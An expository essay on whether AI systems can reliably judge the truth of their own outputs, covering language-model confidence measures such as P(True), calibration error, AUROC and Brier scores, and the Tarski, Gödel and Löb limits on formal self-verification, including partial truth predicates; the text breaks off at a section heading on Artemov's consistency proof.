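# Can AI systems reliably assess the truth of their own outputs?

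## What does it mean for a system to assess its own output?

Self-assessment is any judgement a system makes about whether one of its own outputs is true or correct. Since the 1930s, logicians have studied what a formal system of mathematics can prove about its own proofs. Machine-learning researchers measure how well language models, the programs behind chatbots, separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in applying conclusions from the logicians' theorems to the machine-learning researchers' measurements, and vice versa.

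*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of self-assessment in machine learning. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked a model who the third president of the United States was and sampled five answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again, and George Washington. They then showed the model all five, singled out James Monroe, and asked whether this answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability that the model gives to "True" is its P(True) for that answer. This is self-assessment only in the sense that the model generated the answer it is judging. According to Kadavath and colleagues, a language model typically has no explicit way to tell text it produced from text that somebody else supplied.

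### What the judgement is about

Monroe was the fifth president, so if the question concerns truth, the right reply is "False". This is the question that Kadavath and colleagues mean to ask: the model proposed the answer, but its validity is "an external fact". (They also gloss truth as what humans accept, which is already a small step away from it.)

An experimenter can only score correctness against a given standard, such as an answer key or a set of tests for a program. For trivia questions, Kadavath and colleagues compare strings of characters, so a true answer in unexpected wording can count as wrong. Answer keys also contain errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, on simulated airline customer service. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 tasks.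 The agents' confidence matched their success noticeably better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

Logical consistency is a different property. A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and the idea extends loosely to any body of claims. "Monroe was the third president" contradicts nothing by itself. It conflicts with "Jefferson was the third president" only if we add that just one person was third. A history book that made Monroe third and shifted the other presidents to fit could be free of contradiction and still be false.

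The model could also be judging how well Monroe agrees with its other answers. Output consistency is how concentrated a model's answers are when it answers the same question repeatedly. Here two of the five samples are Jefferson and only one is Monroe, so low agreement happens to count correctly against Monroe. But a model that answered "Monroe" all five times would have perfect output consistency and still be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues use a related score for agents. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the score is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which equals 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails.

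The presidential example mixes these up a little. The question is about truth, but the prompt includes the five samples, so the model can use their agreement to answer. We can't tell from a high P(True) alone whether the model was judging the answer's truth or the samples' agreement.

### One answer or all answers

Self-certification is a system's own guarantee that everything it outputs is true or free of contradiction. Self-assessment concerns a single output, and outside mathematics it is nearly always fallible. Most of the dispute about whether AI systems can check their own outputs depends on this difference.

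Judging single answers well does not let a system guarantee that all of its answers are right. If a system gives a thousand answers, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all thousand are right is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A system that cannot guarantee all of its outputs may still judge most of them well, just as an accountant who would not promise a career without mistakes can still check a column of figures.

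In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. They define trust as the assumption that the system is accurate. A system could be accurate without anyone being in a position to assume so. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a system that is both accurate and trusted must fail on some problems that a human can easily and provably solve. Even one false claim in a billion makes a system inaccurate by their definition, so the theorem leaves open how well a system that is sometimes wrong can judge its own answers.

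### Formal systems and language models

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules of inference, which yield new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. The condition that matters most here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, is that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any given sequence is a proof. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal system for the natural numbers, has a few axioms for addition, multiplication and the successor $x'$ (the number after $x$), together with the induction scheme

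$$\varphi(0) \wedge \forall x\,[\varphi(x) \rightarrow \varphi(x')] \rightarrow \forall x\,\varphi(x),$$

which supplies one axiom for every formula $\varphi$. To prove that $0 + x = x$ for all $x$, for instance, one starts from $0 + 0 = 0$, shows that $0 + x = x$ implies $0 + x' = (0 + x)' = x'$, and applies induction.

A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is also logically consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system isn't necessarily sound. For example, a system whose only axiom is $2 + 2 = 5$ never contradicts itself, but its axiom is false. So when a machine checks a proof, it establishes that the proof follows the system's rules, but the conclusion is guaranteed to be true only if the system is sound.

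Ideally, a formal system could prove its own soundness. Proving its own logical consistency is a more modest goal, but on the usual reading of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot do even that, provided that it is consistent. Yet for each particular number $n$, PA does prove that $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction. It just cannot prove the single sentence that states this for all numbers. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, makes use of this difference. He describes a procedure that deals with each derivation in turn, shows within PA that the procedure always works, and argues that this amounts to a proof of PA's logical consistency. His conclusion goes against the standard reading and depends on what one takes logical consistency to mean, but the difference between proving each case and proving the general sentence exists regardless of that interpretation.

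A language model has no axioms and no rules of inference. It is a large mathematical function that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. To produce an answer, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, which is why the same question can yield Monroe once and Jefferson twice. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a question $x$ is the product

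$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. In post-training, they train it further on examples, human preferences or rewards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that the two stages affect a model's confidence differently, because prediction pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, while rewards push them towards whatever scores well. Even the probabilities learned in the first stage are only as reliable as what people have written.

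The product above is also a poor measure of confidence in a claim. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" make the same claim, and they divide its probability between them. Hence the second question. Xie and colleagues have a model answer, ask "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No", and compute

$$c = \frac{\pi(\text{Yes})}{\pi(\text{Yes}) + \pi(\text{No})}.$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", with the rest on other tokens, then $c$ is 0.75. A simpler method, called verbalised confidence, is to have the model include a confidence level in its reply.

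### Measuring self-assessment

Take $N$ answers, each with a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and a mark $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence is calibrated if, among answers given confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and accuracy $\bar{y}_b$, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

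$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert.$$

The number depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. Xie and colleagues use ten bins with the same number of answers in each, whereas *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen bins of equal width, so small differences between papers may be due to the binning.

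Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), has a plainer meaning than its name: it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{RW} \sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right).$$

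An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that confidence perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, which is why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for confidence levels whose scale means little.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome,

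$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. A system that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Exaggeration does not pay: for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.21 at a stated 70% and 0.25 at a stated 90%.

Two hypothetical systems each give 100 answers and get 80 right. System A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 95% confidence to 70 answers, of which 68 are right, and 60% to the other 30, of which 12 are right.

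| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.075 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | about 0.104 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. B is slightly underconfident on its first group (95% confidence against 97.1% accuracy) and far too confident on its second (60% against 40%), so the weighted average gap is $0.7 \times 0.021 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.075$. B's AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the 80 right answers with each of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 1,600 pairs, the right answer has higher confidence in $68 \times 18 = 1{,}224$, and 352 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is $(1{,}224 + 176)/1{,}600 = 0.875$.

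B is less calibrated but more useful, and the reason is clear when systems can abstain. If a system answers only when its confidence is at least $\tau$, we can describe its performance by the share of questions it answers and its accuracy on those.

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}.$$

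At a threshold of 0.9, B answers 70 questions and gets 97.1% of them right, while A answers none. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses nine and no answer scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. A then scores zero and B scores $68 - 18 = 50$. If a wrong answer loses only one point, both systems answer every question and score 60. B's miscalibration does some harm here, because it loses a net six points on 30 of the questions it answers.

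A user with past results could nearly eliminate B's calibration error by reading its 60% as 40% and its 95% as 97%. This would leave the AUROC unchanged and lower the Brier score to about 0.091. Relabelling would not help A, because A gives every answer the same confidence. *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* reports a similar tension in real models. In a test of eleven small models, better separation of right from wrong answers went with worse calibration, though a group of larger models judged correctness in place of an answer key.

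Withholding low-confidence answers can discard many correct ones, even when the model is strong. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) compares models on 172 examination questions for doctors. On the Spanish version, a confidence threshold of 0.90 kept 130 answers from a model named Jev, and 98.5% of those were right. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had an average confidence of 0.928 and an accuracy of 97.7%. The same threshold kept 135 of its answers and withheld 37, and the published percentages imply that 34 of the 37 were right.

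### What "reliable" could require

The simplest requirement is a low error rate, either in the system's answers or in its judgements about them. A low average error rate may be enough when a person reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

Their remark points to a different requirement, that users know how often a system is wrong and where. Both A and B are wrong one time in five. A's user knows only that rate, whereas B's user also knows roughly where the errors lie and can check those 30 answers first. Calibration and discrimination need not improve together. Rabanser and colleagues find that recent models are better calibrated on both of their sets of tasks but discriminate better on only one.

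On the most demanding reading, the error in a system's stated confidence must stay known on new kinds of question. System B was repaired using 100 answers that somebody had already marked, and those marks don't ensure that a stated 60% will still mean 40% when the subject changes from history to tax law. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia to predict whether it could answer a question. Its Brier score was 0.151 on trivia but 0.431 on a story-completion task, much worse than if it had always predicted 50%. The method of asking can also fail to carry over. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that the P(True) of three models had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 on questions about tables.

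## Can a formal system prove that everything it proves is true?

A proof of soundness would cover every output in advance, including answers to new kinds of question. However, neither Peano arithmetic (PA) nor any consistent formal system that extends it can prove its own soundness. Tarski's theorem on truth, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem explain why. All three need a way for arithmetic to describe its own sentences, even though arithmetic is about numbers.

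### Turning sentences into numbers

Gödel gave every symbol a number and encoded each string of symbols as a single number. According to Serény's *Boolos-style proofs of limitative theorems*, the most common method uses the symbols' numbers as exponents of successive primes. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the formula $0 = 0$ becomes $2^1 \times 3^2 \times 5^1 = 90$. Since a number has only one factorisation into primes, anyone given 90 can recover the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number too. Logicians write $\ulcorner A \urcorner$ for the code of a sentence $A$.

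A mechanical procedure can check proofs, and arithmetic can describe any such procedure. There is therefore an arithmetical formula $\mathrm{Prf}(x, y)$ that is true exactly when $x$ codes a PA proof of the formula coded by $y$. PA gets every particular case right: it proves the true instances of $\mathrm{Prf}$ and disproves the false ones. "The formula coded by $y$ is provable" then becomes

$$\mathrm{Prov}(y) := \exists x\,\mathrm{Prf}(x, y).$$

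If $A$ has a proof, PA can verify that proof and so proves $\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner A \urcorner)$. If $A$ has no proof, a search for one never ends, and PA may be unable to prove that it never ends.

The remaining ingredient is self-reference. The diagonal lemma states that for any formula $A(x)$ with one free variable there is a sentence $D$ such that

$$\mathrm{PA} \vdash D \leftrightarrow A(\ulcorner D \urcorner),$$

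where $\vdash$ means "proves". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* constructs $D$ by substitution. Let $B(x)$ be the formula "if you put the number $x$ into the formula with code $x$, the code of the resulting sentence has property $A$". This formula has a code of its own, $k$. Let $D$ be $B(k)$. Then $D$ is about the sentence that results from putting $k$ into formula number $k$. But formula number $k$ is $B(x)$, and putting $k$ into it gives $B(k)$, which is $D$ itself. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves the equivalence.

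The lemma guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value, which is all the proofs below need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against taking too literally the common description of $D$ as saying of itself that it has property $A$.

### The three theorems

**Tarski.** Suppose some formula $\mathrm{True}(x)$ of arithmetic defined truth for all arithmetical sentences, so that $\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner A \urcorner) \leftrightarrow A$ for every $A$. Apply the diagonal lemma to "not true" to get a sentence $L$ with

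$$L \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner).$$

By assumption, $\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner) \leftrightarrow L$. Together these give $L \leftrightarrow \neg L$, a contradiction, so there is no such formula. (Partial truth predicates, which cover only sentences up to a fixed complexity, escape the argument.)

This means that PA cannot even state its own soundness in the obvious way, because "everything PA proves is true" is not a sentence of arithmetic. The nearest substitute is a reflection principle, which consists of a separate statement for each sentence $A$:

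$$\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner A \urcorner) \rightarrow A.$$

Tarski's theorem also implies that truth and provability differ, because arithmetic can define provability in PA but not truth. So if PA is sound, some true sentences have no proof in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first arrived at incompleteness this way.

**Gödel's second theorem.** Let $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$ be the sentence $\neg\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner 0 = 1 \urcorner)$, which expresses PA's logical consistency. The diagonal lemma, applied to "not provable", gives a sentence $G$ with $G \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$.

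1. Suppose PA proves $G$. Then it also proves $\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$.
2. By the equivalence, PA proves $\neg\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$ as well, which is a contradiction.
3. So if PA is logically consistent, it does not prove $G$.
4. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside PA. Hence PA proves $\mathrm{Con(PA)} \rightarrow G$.
5. If PA proved $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$, it would prove $G$, which step 3 rules out.

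**Löb's theorem.** PA cannot prove every instance of the reflection principle, since the instance for $0 = 1$ would give $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$. Löb found in 1955 exactly which instances it can prove. His theorem states that if PA proves $\Box S \rightarrow S$, where $\Box S$ abbreviates $\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner S \urcorner)$, then PA proves $S$.

The proof uses three conditions on provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* credits to Löb. If PA proves $A$, it proves $\Box A$. PA also proves $\Box(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (\Box A \rightarrow \Box B)$ and $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$. The proof assumes that PA proves $\Box S \rightarrow S$ and uses the diagonal lemma to get a sentence $C$ with $C \leftrightarrow (\Box C \rightarrow S)$.

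1. Applying the first two conditions to $C \rightarrow (\Box C \rightarrow S)$ shows that PA proves $\Box C \rightarrow (\Box\Box C \rightarrow \Box S)$.
2. By the third condition, PA proves $\Box C \rightarrow \Box\Box C$, so it proves $\Box C \rightarrow \Box S$.
3. With the assumption, PA proves $\Box C \rightarrow S$.
4. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence for $C$, so PA proves $C$.
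5. Therefore PA proves $\Box C$ and, by step 3, $S$.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem by taking $S$ to be $0 = 1$. Since PA disproves $0 = 1$, the sentence $\Box(0 = 1) \rightarrow 0 = 1$ is equivalent to $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$. If PA proved $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$, it would therefore also prove $0 = 1$ by Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem, which most people find surprising, says that PA can prove "if PA proves $S$, then $S$ is true" only when it already proves $S$, so the guarantee adds nothing. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If PA could prove "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true," it would also prove the hypothesis itself, without anybody doing any number theory. If the hypothesis were false, PA would then be unsound.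 Critch also proves a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length, so searching only for proofs up to some length, as real computers do, doesn't avoid the problem.

### What the theorems rule out, and when

Let $F$ be any formal system.

| Theorem | What it rules out | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tarski | A formula of arithmetic that is true of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences | The language has addition, multiplication and ordinary logic |
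| Gödel's second | A proof in $F$ of $\mathrm{Con}(F)$ | $F$ is logically consistent, effectively axiomatised and contains enough arithmetic |
| Löb | A proof in $F$ of "if $F$ proves $S$, then $S$", for any $S$ that $F$ does not prove | $F$ is effectively axiomatised and contains enough arithmetic |

"Effectively axiomatised" means that a mechanical procedure can recognise the axioms. If we took every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, the system would be sound and would settle every arithmetical question, but nobody could check a proof in it. The "enough arithmetic" condition is also necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory of addition alone is complete (it proves or disproves every sentence in its language), and so is Tarski's theory of the real numbers.

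The last two theorems also need a provability formula that satisfies conditions like Löb's. J. Barkley Rosser defined a different formula, which counts a proof only if no proof with a smaller code reaches the opposite conclusion. With that formula, PA proves its own "consistency", but only because the definition disqualifies any proof of $0 = 1$ that comes after a proof of $0 \neq 1$. It is therefore open to dispute what makes a sentence express consistency, and Artemov's objection to the usual reading of Gödel is part of that dispute.

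A proof from outside PA can still show that PA is logically consistent. Gerhard Gentzen gave one in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. Someone who doubts PA may also doubt that form of induction, in which case the proof gives them no reason to trust PA.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. A consistent system can also prove that it is inconsistent. Suppose that PA is consistent and we add the false axiom $\neg\mathrm{Con(PA)}$. The enlarged system proves its own inconsistency, yet it is consistent, since otherwise PA would prove $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$, which a consistent PA cannot do.

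### A question that no self-judge gets right

The diagonal trick also works without any mathematics. Suppose an AI system includes a self-judge that looks at any sentence the system produces and must reply "yes" (the sentence is true) or "no" (it rejects the sentence). The system then produces this one:

> The self-judge will reply "no" to this sentence.

The claim in effect predicts that the self-judge will reject it. If the judge replies "yes", the prediction is false and the judge has accepted a false sentence; if it replies "no", the prediction is true and the judge has rejected a true one. Choosing a reply at random doesn't help, because either reply is wrong. More training doesn't help either, because the argument doesn't depend on how the judge works.

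If the self-judge may abstain, it can avoid the error. It has then not replied "no", so the sentence is false, and anyone else can point this out, but the self-judge has left a false sentence unjudged. (Replying with a probability changes the puzzle and allows other ways out.)

This argument applies to language models as it does to any other yes/no judge, but its effect is small. If a test of 1,000 sentences includes this one, the best possible score is 999, and the argument gives no reason why the model should get any of the other 999 wrong.

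### Do the theorems bind AI systems?

The best-known attempt to apply Gödel's theorem to machines is *Minds, machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 1961), which argues that minds are essentially different from machines. Lucas started from the premise that every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. A consistent machine that can do arithmetic therefore has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove "but which we can see to be true".

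Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* summarises a later version by the physicist Roger Penrose that relies on self-trust. Suppose a formal system $F$ captures my reasoning. I know that I am sound, so $F$ is sound, and so is $F'$, which is $F$ plus the assumption that I am $F$. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of $F'$ is true. But $F'$ cannot prove it, so $F$ does not capture my reasoning.

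These arguments are widely thought to fail, and the standard objection goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A person can see that the Gödel sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, but the system can prove this too (step 4 of the proof above). To do better than the system, the person would have to know that it is consistent, which is implausible for a system complicated enough to model a human mind. The same objection applies even more strongly to Penrose's premise "I know that I am sound."

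Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them. That may be true, but it doesn't show that any particular person's beliefs are free of contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* also describes C. H. Whiteley's reply, which uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, though everybody else can see that it is true. Krajewski (2020) argues in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* that the arithmetic Lucas's argument implies is inconsistent. So the theorems give human judges no general advantage over machines.

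Some recent papers on language models rely on a premise much like Lucas's. The plainest case is *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of false outputs by language models. It calls the models "complex formal systems" and infers from Gödel's second theorem that they cannot verify the logical correctness of what they generate. I think both steps are wrong, or at least that the survey gives no good reason for them.

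A computer running a language model follows exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. It can do every multiplication correctly and still output the false statement that Monroe was the third president. One could try to treat the model as a formal system by taking every sentence it might output as an axiom. But the model gives conflicting answers to the same question in different runs, so the resulting system is contradictory. It therefore proves everything, and Gödel's second theorem does not apply to it because the theorem covers only consistent systems.

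The survey's conclusion would not follow even if a language model were a consistent formal system, because Peano arithmetic, too, can check each of its proofs even though it cannot certify them all.

In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) assumes that the reasoning part of a generative system is a consistent, effectively axiomatised theory with enough arithmetic, and counts a sentence as solved if the theory proves or disproves it. It follows that some sentence remains unsolved however far the system expands. The assumption fits a system that accepts an answer only when it comes with a proof in a fixed formal system, but not a model that answers in free text.

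Majumdar defines capability as the probability that the system solves a randomly drawn task. An unsolved sentence may have zero probability of being drawn, in which case failing to solve it would not lower the system's capability. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) assumes, for its result on language models, that the model is coherent and expressive enough. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gödel only as a historical analogy for its own, separate results.

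Löb's theorem applies somewhat beyond formal mathematics, because its proof uses only the three conditions and self-reference. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same conditions. Many of them also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or that its beliefs never contradict each other. Such a logic becomes inconsistent once it can express self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem. The inconsistency matters for anyone who designs an agent around such a logic, but the conditions require an agent to believe the consequences of its beliefs, and language models often fail to draw those consequences.

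Other arguments rely only on the fact that a model is a computer program. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) notes that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. So no language model can do this either, though it may well be right about the programs people show it.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a diagonal argument to show that every model in a given list must err. The argument pairs each model with a question and defines the correct answer to that question to be different from the model's answer. The correct answers can even be chosen so that each model is wrong on all but finitely many questions. But these answers are correct only because they were defined that way, and there is no reason to think that facts about presidents or medicines differ from models' answers in the same pattern.

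*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) argues from this kind of theorem that models cannot eliminate their own false output and therefore need external aids, such as document retrieval. Such aids may be a good idea, but the theorem is a poor argument for them, because a model with a fixed collection of documents is still a computer program and the same construction applies to it.

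Löb's theorem also does not restrict an error rate estimated from people's marks, because the estimate allows for exceptions and rests on evidence from outside the system. If people mark 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find 30 errors, the error rate is about 3%, give or take one percentage point, for questions like those in the sample. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues from Gödel and chaos theory that an agent cannot in general verify how far ahead it can predict, and he ends by pointing to probabilistic or external validation. His proof is only a sketch, and it does not justify the step from the unprovability of logical consistency to the unprovability of claims about prediction.

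The limits of proof extend beyond strange self-referential sentences, which few people ask about. Serény derives both Tarski's theorem and Gödel's first theorem without the diagonal lemma, from the paradox of the least number that cannot be named in fewer than nineteen syllables. There are also examples in ordinary mathematics. Goodstein's theorem, which Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, states that every sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches zero, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. A system that accepted only PA proofs would never accept Goodstein's theorem, but a language model can correctly answer that it is true because the model doesn't have to derive its answers from PA.

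## How much of its own truth can a formal system define and check?

No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but Peano arithmetic (PA) has a partial truth predicate for every level of complexity. PA can use these predicates to prove that any finite part of itself is logically consistent. Artemov's argument that PA can prove the consistency of the whole system also relies on them.

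### Truth one level at a time

Complexity here means how often a sentence alternates between "there is" and "for all". Level 0 contains the sentences that quantify only below some bound, such as "no number strictly between 1 and 17 divides 17". A computer can settle these by checking finitely many cases.

Putting "there is" in front of a level-0 formula gives a $\Sigma_1$ sentence, and putting "for all" in front gives a $\Pi_1$ sentence. Each further level adds a quantifier of the other kind, so a $\Sigma_{n+1}$ sentence has the form $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$ with $\varphi$ in $\Pi_n$, and a $\Pi_{n+1}$ sentence has the form $\forall x\,\varphi(x)$ with $\varphi$ in $\Sigma_n$. $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$ is $\Pi_1$, because it states that for every number $x$, $x$ does not code a proof of $0 = 1$. The twin prime conjecture is $\Pi_2$, because it states that for every number there is a larger pair of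 primes that differ by two. PA proves that each arithmetical sentence is equivalent to one at some level, and a sentence also belongs to all higher levels, since adding unused quantifiers does not change its meaning.

The predicate for level 0, $\mathrm{Tr}_0(y)$, describes the finite check. The check evaluates both sides of each equation, combines the results by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and goes through every case of a bounded quantifier. This procedure is mechanical, so arithmetic can describe it.

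Each higher predicate uses the one below. The sentence $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$ is true if $\varphi(m)$ is true for some number $m$, and $\varphi(m)$ is true if its negation is not. When $\varphi$ is in $\Pi_n$, the negation is in $\Sigma_n$, where $\mathrm{Tr}_n$ already works. So if $y$ codes $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$, and $\mathrm{neg}(y, m)$ is the code of $\neg\varphi(m)$, the definition is

$$\mathrm{Tr}_{n+1}(y) := \exists m\,\neg\mathrm{Tr}_n(\mathrm{neg}(y, m)).$$

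If $y$ does not code a $\Sigma_{n+1}$ sentence, $\mathrm{Tr}_{n+1}(y)$ is false.

Take "there is a smallest number", $\exists x\,\forall y\,(x \le y)$, which is $\Sigma_2$. Applied to its code, $\mathrm{Tr}_2$ unfolds to "for some $m$, the sentence $\exists y\,\neg(m \le y)$ is not true". By the result for level 1, this amounts to "for some $m$, there is no $y$ with $\neg(m \le y)$", which is the original sentence. PA can carry out this unfolding itself. It therefore proves

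$$\mathrm{Tr}_n(\ulcorner S \urcorner) \leftrightarrow S$$

for every $\Sigma_n$ sentence $S$. Each level relies on the one below it, down to level 0, where PA proves by induction that the checking procedure gives the right results.

The levels cannot be merged by defining "true" as "true at some level $n$", because the $n$ in $\mathrm{Tr}_n$ is a label, not a variable. Each level has its own, longer formula, and no single formula can contain all of them. Tarski's theorem also rules out every other way of merging them.

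The liar sentence causes no contradiction when the truth predicate is restricted to a single level. Let $L_n$ be a sentence with $L_n \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{Tr}_n(\ulcorner L_n \urcorner)$. Written out, $L_n$ is a $\Pi_n$ sentence, so $\mathrm{Tr}_n$ does not cover it and is false of it. $L_n$ is therefore true, and $\mathrm{Tr}_{n+1}$ correctly classifies it as true.

If a theory has finitely many axioms, a single partial truth predicate can cover them all. A strong enough theory of this kind can therefore prove that its own axioms are true, by combining each axiom with the equivalence above. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) points this out for theories about numbers and sets of numbers. The theory still cannot prove that everything it derives from the axioms is true, because it would then also prove its own consistency. PA has infinitely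 many induction axioms, at every level of complexity, so no single partial truth predicate covers all its axioms.

### Consistency proofs for finite parts of PA

Andrzej Mostowski proved in 1952 that PA proves the consistency of each of its finitely axiomatised parts. If $F$ is a finite part whose axioms have complexity at most $n$, PA proves each of these axioms, so it also proves that each satisfies $\mathrm{Tr}_n$. It proves that the rules of inference, applied to sentences that satisfy $\mathrm{Tr}_n$, yield only sentences that also satisfy it. PA can then show, by induction on the length of a proof, that every line satisfies $\mathrm{Tr}_n$. Since $0 = 1$ does not, no proof in $F$ ends in $0 = 1$.

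However, a proof from simple axioms may detour through formulas too complex for $\mathrm{Tr}_n$ to cover. PA can deal with this by proving Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem, which shows how to rewrite any proof without such detours.

*The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (2018) gives a stronger form of the result: for each fixed $k$, PA proves that the set of all true $\Sigma_k$ sentences is consistent, whether or not PA can prove them. It follows that no finite list of axioms can replace PA's induction scheme. If one could, finitely many of PA's axioms would imply all the others, and PA would prove $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

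PA can also prove efficiently, for any given $m$, that no PA-proof of at most $m$ symbols ends in a contradiction. Checking every candidate proof takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with $m$. But according to *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026), Pavel Pudlák's work shows that PA has proofs of these statements whose length grows only polynomially. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) reports Pudlák's conjecture that a theory $U$ has no polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements about $U + \mathrm{Con}(U)$.

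### Artemov's selector proof

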